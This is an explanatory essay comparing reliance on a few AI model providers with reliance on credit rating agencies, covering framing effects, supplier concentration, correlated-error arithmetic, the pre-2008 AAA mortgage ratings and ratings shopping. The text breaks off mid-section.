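# When a few AI providers frame the decisions of many institutions: lessons from the credit rating agencies

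## How one supplier's framing can reach many decisions

Banks, public bodies, investors and employers increasingly consult general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, before they have settled on a decision. Staff use them to summarise the problem, list the options and rank the risks. A few companies build most of the models they use. Finance has long had a similar arrangement. Credit rating agencies grade how likely borrowers are to repay, and thousands of institutions lend and invest based on those grades. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the agencies gave top grades to large numbers of mortgage securities that later failed, so their record is an obvious place to look for what can go wrong when many institutions rely on the judgement of the same few firms.

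### Framing

Framing is how a decision is presented to the people who make it: the question posed, the options listed, the categories used and the risks put first. The standard demonstration that framing changes choices is the disease problem. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked 152 people to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease outbreak expected to kill 600 people. Program A would save 200 people. Program B offered a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Of the respondents, 72% chose Program A and 28% chose Program B.

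Another group read about the same two programs in terms of deaths. Under one, 400 people would die, and under the other, there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22% chose the certain outcome. Saving 200 people out of 600 is the same as letting 400 die, so the wording alone moved support for the certain program by 50 points. The lives were hypothetical, but Tversky and Kahneman found similar reversals in choices about money, including some with real money.

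A careful reader can undo this kind of framing by subtracting 200 from 600, but an omission is harder to undo because nothing in the text reveals it. Suppose a city council has to close a £6 million gap in next year's budget, and the finance officer asks an AI model for ways to do it. The answer lists five options, each with sensible pros and cons: raise parking charges, cut library hours, freeze hiring, postpone road repairs, or sell a depot. The council costs all five and votes to freeze hiring and sell the depot. The answer contains no factual errors, but it leaves out refinancing the city's older loans at a lower rate, which would have closed half the gap. As a result, nobody costs that option or votes on it.

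A long-serving treasurer or a favourite consultant can already cause a council to overlook an option, but treasurers in different cities tend to overlook different ones. If two hundred councils put the same question to the same model, and its answers usually omit refinancing, all two hundred can end up leaving that option out of their budgets in the same year.

### Rating agencies as gatekeepers

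A credit rating is an opinion about how likely a borrower is to repay a debt in full and on time, expressed as a letter grade. AAA is the top grade on the most familiar scale. Rating agencies are firms whose analysts study a borrower or security, choose a grade, publish it, and revise it when circumstances change.

The economic case for rating agencies is that they save investors from repeating the same work. Working out whether a company can service its bonds takes about the same effort whether one investor uses the result or ten thousand do. *The Economics of Credit Rating Agencies* (Sangiorgi and Spatt, 2017) accepts this argument and describes ratings as an efficient response to economies of scale, but it also describes a drawback. Investors who can look up a grade have less reason to investigate for themselves, so an error in the grade affects everyone who relied on it instead of investigating.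 Several agencies can also make the same mistake if they use the same methods.

Economists call such a firm a gatekeeper, meaning a private firm whose judgement others rely on before they lend, invest, vote or approve. A borrower with a poor credit rating, for example, pays more to borrow or cannot borrow at all. Sangiorgi and Spatt also count auditors, stock analysts and proxy advisers (firms that advise shareholders how to vote) as gatekeepers, but they note that auditors confirm what has already happened, which leaves little room for disagreement, while rating agencies assess future risks. Much of what an institution asks an AI model at the framing stage is also about the future, so the answer can't be checked against existing records, and a slant in it is hard to tell from a reasonable opinion.

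Ratings can also change what they measure. A downgrade raises the borrower's cost of funding, which can alter the investments the borrower makes. Lists of options may work similarly, because an option that nobody lists gets no costings, and without them it is less likely to appear on the next list.

An AI provider is a company that builds a general-purpose model and sells access to it directly or inside other firms' products. It is a gatekeeper only when clients rely on it for judgement, as the council in the example did, and not when a bank has a model reformat a spreadsheet. A credit rating is typically a single public grade that anyone can later compare with what the borrower did, whereas an AI answer is usually private and varies. *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025) points out that a language model can give different answers to the same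 query at different times. This variation may keep some errors from being shared across clients, but it also hides the shared errors that remain, because nobody outside the provider can compare the answers.

### How many institutions, how few suppliers

Nearly nine in ten significant euro area banks, broadly the large ones that the European Central Bank (ECB) supervises directly, now use generative AI, The Brussels Times reported in *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026). In the speech *Technology is neutral, governance is not*, ECB Supervisory Board member Machado (2026) described AI spreading from specialist modelling teams into contract review, the interpretation of regulations and internal policy work. These uses matter more here than the share of banks using AI, because this work involves deciding what the question is.

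Supervisors are also using AI more. About three quarters of 35 supervisory authorities that gave data to the trade publication Central Banking used AI in 2026, up from 24.2% in the previous year's exercise, and summarising was the most common use, according to Central Banking's *Supervisors report sharp increase in AI adoption* (2026). The sample is small and its membership may have changed between the two years, but that alone is unlikely to explain a threefold rise. Adoption across the wider economy is lower. About 20% of EU enterprises used at least one AI technology in 2025, up roughly 6.5 percentage points in a year, according to Eurostat figures in EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026).

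Few of these institutions let AI make the decision itself. In a 2026 survey, only 5% of asset managers gave AI autonomous or semi-autonomous authority over investment recommendations or trades, according to a Brussels Times report on a speech by the ECB's president, Christine Lagarde. So for now, models influence most decisions through what people read before they decide.

Many financial institutions use the same few AI providers. In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), 76% of financial firms used models from OpenAI, 57% used Google's, 35% used Anthropic's and 15% used those of the Chinese company DeepSeek. Among regulators, 48% used OpenAI's models, so a bank and its supervisor may well be reading summaries from the same source. The firms' shares add up to more than 100% because many use several providers. This can reduce their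 reliance on any one provider, but a firm with three contracts may still send most of its questions to one model.

In ESMA's *AI adoption and trends in securities markets* (2026), a survey published by the EU's securities regulator, Microsoft was the main AI supplier for 47% of firms, OpenAI for 20% and Amazon for 8%. About 69% of firms named a second supplier. Only 8% of the suppliers named were based in the EU. Finance Magnates' *Finance Firms Keep 87% of AI Use Cases Internal* cautions against reading these numbers as market shares, because they count which supplier each of 344 firms ranked first by fees and don't measure workload or total spending. Supplier contracts also don't cover all AI use. In the ESMA survey, 74% of respondents let employees use public AI tools, 39% without restriction, while 32% had a formal policy.

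### Which layer the firms share

Institutions can share an AI supplier in several ways, which carry different risks. The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) divides the generative AI supply chain into chips, cloud computing, training data, pre-trained models and the applications people use. Chips are the most concentrated layer, but they do not influence which options an answer contains. The other layers need separate treatment.

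A tilt or an omission takes effect in the model. Separate contracts are weak evidence of separate models because, as Finance Magnates notes, firms can reach the same model through another vendor's cloud. Open-weight models, whose internal parameters anyone can download, free a client from the vendor's infrastructure. The Financial Stability Board expects them to ease dependence on particular providers, but they do less for diversity of judgement. If a hundred banks each run the same downloaded model on their own machines, they have no common supplier from day to day but still share the model's leanings.

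The supply of cloud computing is more concentrated than the supply of models. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) found that the three largest suppliers made up 73% of all the cloud providers that firms reported, 44% of the model providers and 33% of the data providers. An ECB review of credit-scoring and fraud-detection systems (2025) found that most banks in the sample built their own models and hosted them with cloud companies. An outage could stop many of those banks at once, but sharing a cloud company would not by itself give them the same view of a borrower.

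A missing option in a list is harder to notice than an outage, because nothing alerts the user to it. In June 2026, a US export-control directive on two advanced models led their provider to suspend access, and everyone affected knew. European users were cut off abruptly, as The Brussels Times reported, and access to one of the models came back weeks later.

The Financial Stability Board describes a market in which large, established data collectors have a growing advantage. If rival AI companies train on much the same data, their models may have the same gaps and make the same errors.

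Packaged software is the layer that institutions most easily overlook. Cecchetti and colleagues note that Copilot comes with Microsoft's Office tools, Gemini comes with Google's search engine, and Zoom has an assistant that summarises meetings. An organisation can acquire an AI adviser this way without choosing one. Its committees may start a meeting from an AI summary of the previous one, even though its purchasing records list only a word processor and a video-call licence.

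### Two hundred lenders

A small calculation shows why a bias shared by many advisers matters more than a bias of the same size that varies from adviser to adviser. Suppose 200 lenders each consider a borderline loan, and each would approve it with probability 0.5. Each lender's adviser frames the loan in a way that raises that probability to 0.6 or lowers it to 0.4, with equal chances of either.

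If each lender has its own adviser and the tilts are independent, the tilts largely cancel. The expected number of approvals is 100. The variance is 200 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 50, which gives a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of about 7.

If all 200 lenders share one adviser, the tilt goes the same way for everyone. The expected total is still 100, but the total now clusters around 80 or around 120. Chance differences between lenders contribute a variance of 200 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48. The common tilt moves the total by 20 in one direction or the other, which contributes 20² = 400. The combined variance is 448, so the standard deviation is about 21. The total lands at 80 or below, or at 120 or above, about 0.6% of the time with separate advisers and slightly more than half the time with one.

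In the cases in between, an adviser with *n* clients also adds (0.1 × *n*)² to the variance of 48. The middle rows of the table use the proportions of first-ranked suppliers from the ESMA survey, but only as an illustration.

| Who advises the 200 lenders | Standard deviation of total approvals |
|---|---|
| 200 separate advisers | 7.1 |
| Three advisers with 94, 40 and 16 clients; 50 lenders with their own | 12.5 |
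| The same, but the two largest advisers resell one model | 15.2 |
| One adviser for all | 21.2 |

No single lender could detect the difference from its own files, because each approves 60% or 40% of such loans under either arrangement. Only someone who adds up approvals across the whole market would see the swing. Having more lenders does not remove the swing if they all share one adviser. With 2,000 lenders, the standard deviation of total approvals stays at about 10% of the number of loans, whereas with separate advisers it shrinks to about 1%.

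The 10-point tilt is an assumption, and real lenders already move together because they face the same economy. The calculation also doesn't account for whether the loans were good. A shared adviser that is right more often than the 200 it replaces could improve the average decision and still make the bad years worse.

Whether AI advice behaves like the table's last row or its first depends on whether the errors of different institutions, and of different models, coincide, which is a factual question. The calculation also assumed that the tilt had no purpose and was as likely to go up as down. But rating agencies have paying customers and AI providers have commercial interests, so it matters whose interests affect the advice and whether they tilt every answer in the same direction. Governments have tried several remedies on rating agencies and on the firms that advise shareholders, including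 disclosure, registration and removing ratings from official rules. The results differ enough to help in choosing remedies for AI.

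## Mortgage securities rated AAA before 2008

The 200 lenders in the last calculation erred together because they shared a biased adviser. Something similar happened in the American mortgage market in the 2000s. Three rating agencies, Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch, gave their top grade to tens of thousands of securities made from home loans, and investors around the world bought them largely because of that grade. The agencies had misjudged how many borrowers would stop paying and, above all, how likely they were to stop paying at the same time.

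### How three agencies became gatekeepers

John Moody started grading railway bonds in 1909, using letters that an investor could understand without reading the railway's accounts. On S&P's scale, BBB- is the lowest "investment grade" rating, and everything below it is "junk". The letters became a common language because they apply to any kind of debt. An investor can use them to compare a toll road's debt with a carmaker's or with a pool of home loans, and a pension fund's trustees can simply tell its managers to buy nothing below BBB-.

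When S&P and Moody's downgraded a $1.1 billion Chrysler debt issue in 1991, the company's interest costs rose by $38 million a year, or about 3.5% of the debt, according to the legal scholar Partnoy in *The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets?* (1999).

Regulators gave credit ratings legal force. They began writing ratings into their rules in the 1930s, and in 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) tied brokers' capital requirements to the ratings of the bonds they owned. The SEC counted only ratings from a "nationally recognized statistical rating organization" (NRSRO), and the first firms to qualify were Moody's, S&P and Fitch. The SEC did not define the term before 2006, according to *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, the 2011 report of a two-year inquiry by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. Newcomers therefore had no clear standard to meet, and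 the three agencies came to issue about 98% of all ratings.

Other rules worked similarly. Levin (2010), the subcommittee's chairman, noted in *Opening Statement of Senator Carl Levin* that a bank's required capital depended partly on the ratings of its investments, and that some investors, such as pension funds, could not hold junk-rated securities.

Partnoy calls the resulting power a "regulatory license", under which a private firm, rather than the regulator, determines what a legal rule does in practice. If a fund may buy only investment-grade bonds, the bonds it may buy depend on the agency's grades. Partnoy developed the idea to explain why the agencies had prospered since the mid-1970s even as their ratings became less informative. The agencies had failed to anticipate a string of defaults in the 1990s, and most ratings stayed the same when the credit quality of most bonds plummeted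 in October 1998. Partnoy argues that issuers were paying for access to regulated buyers. They would keep paying even if the grades gave investors no new information, so an agency had less to lose by being wrong.

Some people in the industry shared the worry. In 1995 a senior Moody's executive, Thomas McGuire, called the use of ratings in regulation a "chronic sickness" of the business. By contrast, the finance scholar Kenneth Lehn argued that the press would not run hundreds of stories about rating changes if ratings carried no information.

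The mortgage crisis fits the licence argument only in part. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, a national panel that reported in 2011, found that investors relied on the agencies "often blindly", and that rules required them to do so only in some cases. Some of the largest losses fell on banks that had put the securities together, such as Citigroup and Merrill Lynch, and the commission says these banks had believed their own models. But capital rules rewarded banks for holding AAA securities, so it is hard to say how much the banks were motivated by the rules and how much by misplaced confidence.

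AI providers have no comparable licence. A bank's capital requirement does not fall when a general-purpose AI model classifies a loan as safe. It is therefore easier to drop an AI provider than it was to ignore Moody's, provided the client notices a reason to do so.

### From a pool of mortgages to a AAA security

To make mortgage securities, a bank pooled many home loans and calculated how much money the borrowers' payments would bring in. It then drew up a "waterfall", which set the order in which investors would be paid. Each place in that order is a tranche. As Levin explained, a tranche is a claim on the pool's income, not a collection of particular mortgages. The top tranche is paid first and the bottom one gets whatever is left, so the bottom tranche takes the first losses when homeowners stop paying.

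In principle, a bank can pool subprime loans, which go to people with poor credit records, and make a security much safer than any one of them, because many loans have to fail before the top tranche loses money. The agency estimated the pool's losses and worked out how much cushion the top tranche needed beneath it to be rated AAA. With a lower estimate, the cushion could be thinner and the bank could sell more AAA securities from the same loans.

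There was little evidence for these estimates. Traditional 30-year fixed-rate mortgages had default rates of 1% to 2%, but lenders had moved on to other products. Interest-only loans grew from 0.6% of new mortgages and home equity loans in 2000 to about 33% in 2005, according to Barron's figures cited by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. The agencies had little data on how such loans would perform, so they relied on assumptions.

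They also worked at a distance from the borrowers. Moody's did not have the individual loan files for a subprime pool that The New York Times followed through the rating process. "We aren't loan officers," said Claire Robinson, who ran asset-backed finance at Moody's. She described the firm's expertise as statistical, using past performance to estimate what percentage of 1,000 borrowers would pay. That method works only if new borrowers resemble past ones, and it can't detect a false income on an application form. Some staff knew the forms were unreliable. In August 2006 an S&P employee wrote of "rampant appraisal and underwriting fraud" in the industry, in an email that Levin read out.

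### A pool of ten loans

A small example shows how much depends on whether loans default together. A pool holds ten equal loans, each with a 10% chance of default, and a loan that defaults pays back nothing. The bottom tranche absorbs the first two defaults and the middle tranche absorbs the third. The senior tranche loses money only if four or more loans default.

If the defaults are independent, meaning that one borrower's default does not change the chance of another's, the chances of zero, one, two and three defaults are 34.9%, 38.7%, 19.4% and 5.7%. That leaves a chance of about 1.3% for four or more.

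Now suppose that one year in ten is bad. House prices fall everywhere, nobody can refinance, and every loan's chance of default rises to 50%. In the other nine years it is 5.6%, which keeps the average at 10%. The chance of four or more defaults is 82.8% in a bad year and about 0.15% in a normal one. The overall chance is 0.1 × 82.8% + 0.9 × 0.15%, or about 8.4%. The senior tranche has become more than six times as risky, although each loan's average chance of default is unchanged.

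Banks then repeated the process with lower-ranking securities from many pools, putting them into a new pool and dividing its income into new tranches. The product is called a collateralized debt obligation, or CDO. Levin gave the example of a CDO that holds BBB securities from 100 different mortgage pools. Its top tranche could again receive a AAA rating.

In the example, a bank could combine the thin middle tranches from ten pools (100 loans in total) and create a new senior tranche that loses money only if four or more of the ten fail. If all defaults are independent, each middle tranche has a 7.0% chance of failing, and the new senior tranche has only a 0.4% chance of losing money. The new tranche appears more than three times as safe as the senior tranches of the original pools, even though it consists entirely of claims that rank below them.

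That safety disappears if the same bad year hits all ten pools. Each middle tranche then has about a 95% chance of failing, and at least four of the ten are practically certain to fail. The CDO's senior tranche therefore loses money in every bad year, which is 10% of the time.

The table gives the chance that each senior tranche loses money. The middle row assumes that defaults are independent but that the agency estimated a default rate of 10% when the true rate is 15%.

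| What is true of the loans | Senior tranche of one pool | Senior tranche of the CDO |
|---|---|---|
| 10% default rate, independent | 1.3% | 0.4% |
| 15% default rate, independent | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| 10% on average, with a shared one-in-ten bad year | 8.4% | 10.0% |

Raising the default rate by half makes the pool's senior tranche about four times as risky and the CDO's senior tranche about 24 times as risky. The economists Joshua Coval, Jakub Jurek and Erik Stafford pointed out this sensitivity in 2009. Errors that would barely affect the rating of an ordinary bond grow when a bank divides a pool into tranches, and grow again when it builds a CDO out of those tranches.

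Real pools held far more than ten loans, but a larger pool doesn't remove a shared risk, just as adding lenders didn't help when they shared an adviser. With 1,000 loans and the same 40% threshold, the senior tranche would be almost riskless if the loans defaulted independently, but it would still take losses one year in ten if they shared the same bad years.

### Where the assumptions failed

Investors expected losses in one region to be offset by loans that performed well in another, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. But many subprime borrowers depended on rising house prices, so borrowers in Florida and California could default at the same time for the same reason. They had taken loans with low initial payments and planned to refinance before the payments went up, which lenders would allow only if the house was still worth enough. More than $2.5 trillion of adjustable-rate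 mortgages were due to reset in 2006 and 2007, and house prices peaked in 2006. By January 2007 nearly 10% of subprime loans were delinquent, up 68% in a year, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations.

The design of the securities spread the error further. *The Alchemy of CDO Credit Ratings* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2009) examined 3,912 tranches of CDOs backed by corporate loans and found that the deals were strikingly uniform, though this is only indirect evidence about mortgage securities. Their broader analysis of the collapse, *The Credit Rating Crisis* (2009), argues that uniform structures compounded the errors in the rating models. When many deals follow one template, a flaw in the model behind it affects them all.

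A common view is that banks designed CDOs to exploit simple rating models. If so, the rating errors could not have averaged out, even if a model was right about the typical loan. When a model underestimates the risk of one kind of loan and overestimates the risk of another, banks will fill their deals with the first kind. Suppliers and job applicants who know that a particular AI model will screen their bids or CVs have a similar incentive to tailor them to that model.

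Human judgement did not reliably correct the models either. Griffin and Tang separated the contribution of a leading agency's model to CDO ratings from that of its staff's discretion, and found that the agency often made adjustments beyond the model that enlarged the AAA tranche. Organisations that use AI often promise that a person will review the output, but the people who had the final say on these ratings often loosened the standard.

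It is harder to tell whether they did so in bad faith. Raghavan (2019), in *Rating Analyst Degrees of Freedom*, compares rating analysts with psychologists who try several analyses and report the one that works. An analyst has to decide how much data to collect and which statistical technique to use, and someone who already believes that defaults will be low can make a series of defensible choices that confirm that belief. Raghavan does not claim to have shown that this happened, but argues that such errors are easy to rationalise afterwards, so a regulator looking at the finished model often can't tell an honest mistake from a dishonest one.

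The agencies were also slow to apply what they learned. In July 2006 S&P revised its mortgage model to project much higher defaults on risky loans and require 40% more protection against loss for BBB subprime securities. S&P used the new model for new ratings but did not retest the securities it had already rated. Moody's also strengthened its model without retesting earlier ratings. Retesting would probably have led to downgrades and angered the issuers, who paid for the ratings. As a result, two securities with equally weak loans could have different ratings because one had come to market a few months earlier.

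### The downgrades

Moody's gave AAA ratings to 42,625 residential mortgage securities from 2000 to 2007, the inquiry commission's chairman said at a hearing on the firm (Angelides, 2010). It rated 9,029 of them in 2006, more than 30 every working day. By comparison, the commission counted only six private-sector companies in the United States with an AAA rating. The mortgage securities that Moody's rated AAA in 2006 were worth $869 billion, and 83% were later downgraded, according to the chairman's statement in HuffPost's *FCIC Testimony*.

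Most of the collapse in ratings came in bursts. In the first week of July 2007 S&P was still rating new mortgage securities, and it issued more than 1,500 such ratings that week. On 10 July Moody's downgraded 399 subprime securities, and S&P put 612 on watch and downgraded 498 of them two days later. On 30 January 2008 S&P downgraded, or warned that it might downgrade, more than 6,300 subprime securities and 1,900 CDOs.

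The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published a chart, excerpted below, that uses BlackRock data to show how many AAA mortgage securities had fallen to junk by February 2010. Alt-A loans required little or no proof of income, and option ARMs let borrowers pay so little each month that their debt grew.

| Year of issue | Prime, fixed rate | Alt-A, fixed rate | Option ARM | Subprime |
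|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 3% | 10% | 50% | 11% |
| 2005 | 39% | 73% | 76% | 53% |
| 2006 | 81% | 96% | 97% | 93% |
| 2007 | 92% | 98% | 97% | 91% |

The subcommittee's press release, *Senate Investigations Subcommittee Releases Levin-Coburn Report On the Financial Crisis* (2011), puts the share at over 90% for all AAA mortgage securities from 2006 and 2007, but the chart shows 81% for prime fixed-rate securities from 2006, so the claim is best supported for subprime securities. The chart counts only downgrades to junk, whereas the 83% for Moody's counts any downgrade. A downgrade is a change of opinion rather than a missed payment, so neither figure measures how much money investors lost.

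The share of subprime AAA securities that became junk rose from 11% for those issued in 2004 to 93% for those issued in 2006. This rise is hard to explain by carelessness about individual deals, which would have produced bad ratings at a similar rate every year. Borrowers from 2004, unlike those from 2006, had time to refinance or sell while house prices were still rising. Lending standards also slipped between those years, but the pattern was the same for prime loans.

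The downgrades affected as many institutions as the original rating errors had. When securities lost their investment-grade status, many investors had to sell them at the same time. The market for subprime securities froze and then collapsed, which is why the subcommittee called the mass downgrades perhaps the most important immediate trigger of the crisis. Insurance Journal (2011) reported the reply that the downgrades reflected a decline in credit quality and did not cause it. That is right about the mortgages, since borrowers would have defaulted whatever grade the securities had. But it doesn't explain the forced sales, which happened because so many rules and mandates depended on the grade. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission put the collapse of the housing bubble first among the causes, but it also concluded that the crisis could not have happened without the agencies.

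An AI provider can cause a sudden shift of this kind without announcing it. If a new version of a model starts describing a certain type of loan as risky, clients that use it may all become more cautious in the same week, and each may think it reached that view independently.

### Whether correct ranking was enough

In *Testimony of Raymond W. McDaniel*, Moody's chief executive argued that nobody could reasonably have allowed for what followed when rating the securities. He said the subprime loans behind the 2006 securities Moody's rated had at first performed much like those in the recessions of 2000 and 2001, and that the AAA securities had enough protection to withstand such losses easily. That may well be true, but house prices rose throughout the earlier period, so that period was a poor test of what would happen when they fell. S&P's 2006 revision also shows that an agency could foresee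 higher defaults a year before the downgrades.

Ratings also still put securities in the right order of risk. Between 1900 and 1943, 10% of the debt that Moody's rated Aaa, its version of AAA, defaulted, compared with more than 40% of debt rated Ba, just below investment grade, according to a 1958 study by W. Braddock Hickman that Partnoy cites. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations noted that, in S&P's own record up to mid-September 2007, 0.04% of mortgage securities first rated AAA had defaulted, against 1.09% of those first rated BBB. The order was correct and the default rates were very low, even though the mass downgrades had begun two months earlier. Defaults take time to reach the higher tranches, so a cumulative default rate can stay low long after the loans have gone bad.

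Ranking the tranches of a single deal by risk takes little skill. The waterfall guarantees the order, because the senior tranche cannot lose money until the tranches below it have been wiped out. In the ten-loan example, the senior tranche is safer than the middle one under every assumption, including those that make the senior tranche several times as risky as it looked.

Ranking securities from different deals is harder, and the order can be wrong there too. In the example, the CDO's senior tranche is safer than the other senior tranche if defaults are independent, with a 0.4% chance of loss against 1.3%, but riskier if there is a shared bad year, at 10.0% against 8.4%. The real ratings were also unreliable across deals. AAA securities made from subprime loans in 2004 held their grade far better than AAA securities made from prime fixed-rate loans in 2006, of which 81% became junk. An investor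 who had only the ratings could not have told them apart, and one who also knew the loan type would probably have chosen the prime securities, which did worse.

Some investors need only a correct ranking of bonds by risk, while others also need to know how much the bonds are likely to lose. A hedge fund that buys the safer of two bonds and bets against the other needs only the ranking. A bank also needs the likely loss to decide how much capital to hold. If it sets aside $2 for every $100 of AAA securities because it expects almost no losses, a $5 loss wipes out that capital, even if the ranking was correct and BBB securities lost $60. Capital rules treated AAA as a fixed level of safety, and investment mandates used BBB- as a fixed cutoff. Levin gave historical expected losses of less than 0.05% for AAA and less than 1% for BBB, and many users took the grades to mean roughly that for any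 security in any year.

The same distinction applies when a bank asks an AI model to sort its suppliers into high, medium and low risk. The model may rank the suppliers correctly and still mark too few of them as high risk. If the bank's committee reviews only the suppliers marked "high", it will miss the others that should have been in that group.

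## Who pays for a credit rating

Before 2008, the banks that assembled mortgage securities paid agencies to rate those securities. Economists call this issuer-pays, because the issuer of the debt pays for its rating. Under the older investor-pays arrangement, the people who use ratings pay for them, usually by subscription. Many critics blame issuer-pays for the inflated AAA ratings, and the evidence partly supports them. But ratings can be too generous even when every agency is honest, and adding agencies can make the problem worse.

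### From printed manuals to issuers' fees

John Moody published his first ratings in 1909, in a volume that investors bought. No regulation or investment mandate referred to ratings yet, so investors must have bought it for the information. In *The Value of Ratings*, Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt (2024) found that the ratings changed bond yields and reduced the gap between what different investors knew.

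Investors paid for ratings for about sixty years. Then Moody's began to charge issuers, and S&P made the same switch in July 1974, four years later, according to Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*

One explanation for why rating agencies switched from charging investors to charging issuers is the spread of photocopiers. An agency that depends on subscriptions has to stop its subscribers from passing the ratings on, and cheap copying made that much harder. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) cites the economist Lawrence White's observation that the switch coincided with the spread of low-cost copying.

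Copying explains why the agencies needed a new source of income, but not why issuers agreed to pay. A history by the think tank Demos points to regulation, as Partnoy did, because issuers needed a rating whether or not investors were willing to pay for it. The timing fits this account only loosely. The SEC's capital rule for brokers came in 1975, after both agencies had switched to charging issuers, so it can't have caused the change. But older rules already referred to ratings, and the bankruptcy of the Penn Central railway in the early 1970s may have made issuers keener to prove that they were safe. The two explanations are compatible, since copying affected the agencies' income from investors and regulation affected issuers' demand for ratings.

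How much blame the payment model deserves depends partly on regulation. White argues in *Credit Rating Agencies and the Financial Crisis* that people who want to regulate the agencies more tightly ignore how the agencies became so central. If regulators had never required ratings, an issuer would have had less reason to pay for an inflated one.

### How honest agencies produce biased ratings

Suppose a bank is selling a security whose true quality is 70 on a scale of 0 to 100, and a score of 75 or more earns a AAA rating. Two agencies assess it honestly. Each is equally likely to overestimate or underestimate the quality by 10 points, and their errors are independent. Over many such securities, each agency's scores are right on average.

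In a practice called ratings shopping, the bank asks both agencies for a preliminary view, then hires the one with the higher score and publishes its rating. The possible pairs of scores are 80 and 80, 80 and 60, 60 and 80, and 60 and 60, all equally likely. The bank can publish an 80 in three cases out of four, so the average published score is (80 + 80 + 80 + 60) / 4 = 75. The published scores are five points too high on average, although neither agency lied. Three quarters of these securities get a AAA rating that they don't deserve, compared with half if the bank could ask only one agency.

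Issuers had been paying for ratings since the 1970s, so shopping alone does not explain why ratings became so inflated in the 2000s. Skreta and Veldkamp identified the growing complexity of the assets as a possible trigger. Agencies reach similar conclusions about a simple bond, which leaves the issuer little to choose between. The table compares the security above with a simple bond of the same quality, for which each agency's error is only 2 points.

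| Agencies consulted | Complex security: average published score | Complex security: share rated AAA | Simple bond: average published score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0 | 50% | 70.0 |
| 2 | 75.0 | 75% | 71.0 |
| 3 | 77.5 | 88% | 71.5 |
| 5 | 79.4 | 97% | 71.9 |

The simple bond never gets a AAA rating, however many agencies the issuer asks. The bias grows in proportion to the size of the errors, so a market can keep the same payment model and the same honest agencies for thirty years and develop a serious problem only when a new, hard-to-assess product arrives.

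The bias also depends on how often the agencies disagree. If they always made the same error, the bank would gain nothing by asking both, and the average published score would be 70. With the 200 lenders, independent errors helped because every adviser's view counted and the errors largely cancelled. But when an issuer publishes only the highest score, independent errors increase the bias because they give it more scores to choose from.

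An investor who saw both scores could average them and be right on average again, but investors often did not know a second score existed. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) quotes Brian Clarkson, then president of Moody's, who acknowledged that "there is a lot of rating shopping that goes on". He added that the market did not know which agencies had seen a deal without being hired to rate it.

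Experienced investors might still guess that published ratings run high and correct for it. But as Becker and Milbourn point out, the investors who most need ratings are the least able to do this, and regulations can't do it at all. A capital rule that refers to AAA applies equally to a rating the bank shopped for and one it didn't.

### When an agency inflates to win business

Now suppose that one of the two agencies stops being honest and gives every security an 80, so the bank always has an 80 to publish. The honest agency can compete only for the half of the deals that it also rates 80, and if the bank picks between the two at random in those deals, the honest agency gets a quarter of the work. The bank never publishes the honest agency's 60s, so anyone comparing the two agencies' published ratings for these securities would see only 80s from both.

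Bolton and colleagues modeled when an agency would inflate a rating. In their model, a security is equally likely to be good or bad, and a good one never defaults. The agency forms a private view of the security and proposes a rating, and the issuer pays only if it wants the rating published. No issuer buys a bad rating, so the agency earns its fee only by proposing a good one. If the agency rates a security good against its own view and the security defaults, investors learn that the rating was inflated and ignore the agency from then on.

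An agency that privately thinks a security is bad therefore weighs a certain fee against a possible loss. It inflates the rating if

fee > *e* × *p* × *R*

where *e* is the probability that its private view is correct, *p* is the probability that a bad security defaults, and *R* is the value of the future profits it would lose.

In an invented example, an agency's fee is $500,000, its view is right 80% of the time and its future profits are worth $10 million. If 20% of bad securities default, the expected cost of lying is 0.8 × 0.2 × $10 million = $1.6 million, which is more than the fee, so the agency tells the truth. In a boom, when rising prices keep most weak borrowers from defaulting, perhaps only 5% of bad securities default. The expected cost of lying then falls to $400,000, which is less than the fee, so the agency inflates the rating. With these numbers, the agency inflates ratings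 when fewer than 6.25% of bad securities default.

Reputation thus restrains agencies least in good times, when most of the loans that later go bad are made. The fee also tends to rise in a boom. In the model, some investors take ratings at face value, and the more of them there are, the more an issuer can charge for a highly rated security and the more it will pay the agency. Sophisticated investors recognize inflated ratings and pay no extra.

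A large client weakens the restraint further, because it brings more fees. Bolton and colleagues cite an SEC sample in which 12 banks and other arrangers accounted for 80% of the subprime mortgage deals, and 11 accounted for 92% of the CDO deals. An agency that was strict with one of them risked losing future business as well as the fee for the deal at hand.

The model assumes that investors can always tell, after a default, whether the agency had lied. Bolton and colleagues call this assumption "somewhat extreme". In a housing crash, an agency can plausibly blame the economy for defaults, so real agencies probably face a smaller expected penalty than the formula implies.

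Bolton and colleagues found that a market with two rating agencies is often less efficient than a monopoly. Two ratings contain more information than one, but the issuer can shop for the better one. Competition has mixed effects on an agency's temptation to lie, because a monopolist can charge more for an inflated rating but has more future profit to lose if investors catch it.

In the model, an agency gains nothing by inflating a rating if issuers pay the fee upfront, whatever the rating turns out to be. But an issuer can still pay two agencies and publish the better rating, so the five-point bias in the example remains. Removing that bias requires disclosure of every rating the issuer asked for. Upfront fees also give an agency less reason to invest in accurate methods, because it gets paid regardless.

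### What happened when S&P changed its payer

S&P's switch let Jiang and colleagues test whether who pays affects the rating. Between 1970 and 1974, Moody's charged issuers while S&P still charged investors, and both agencies rated many of the same bonds. The researchers compared the two agencies' ratings of each corporate bond in a sample issued from 1971 to 1978. Moody's is a useful benchmark because a recession or a change in the kinds of companies that borrow would affect both agencies' ratings.

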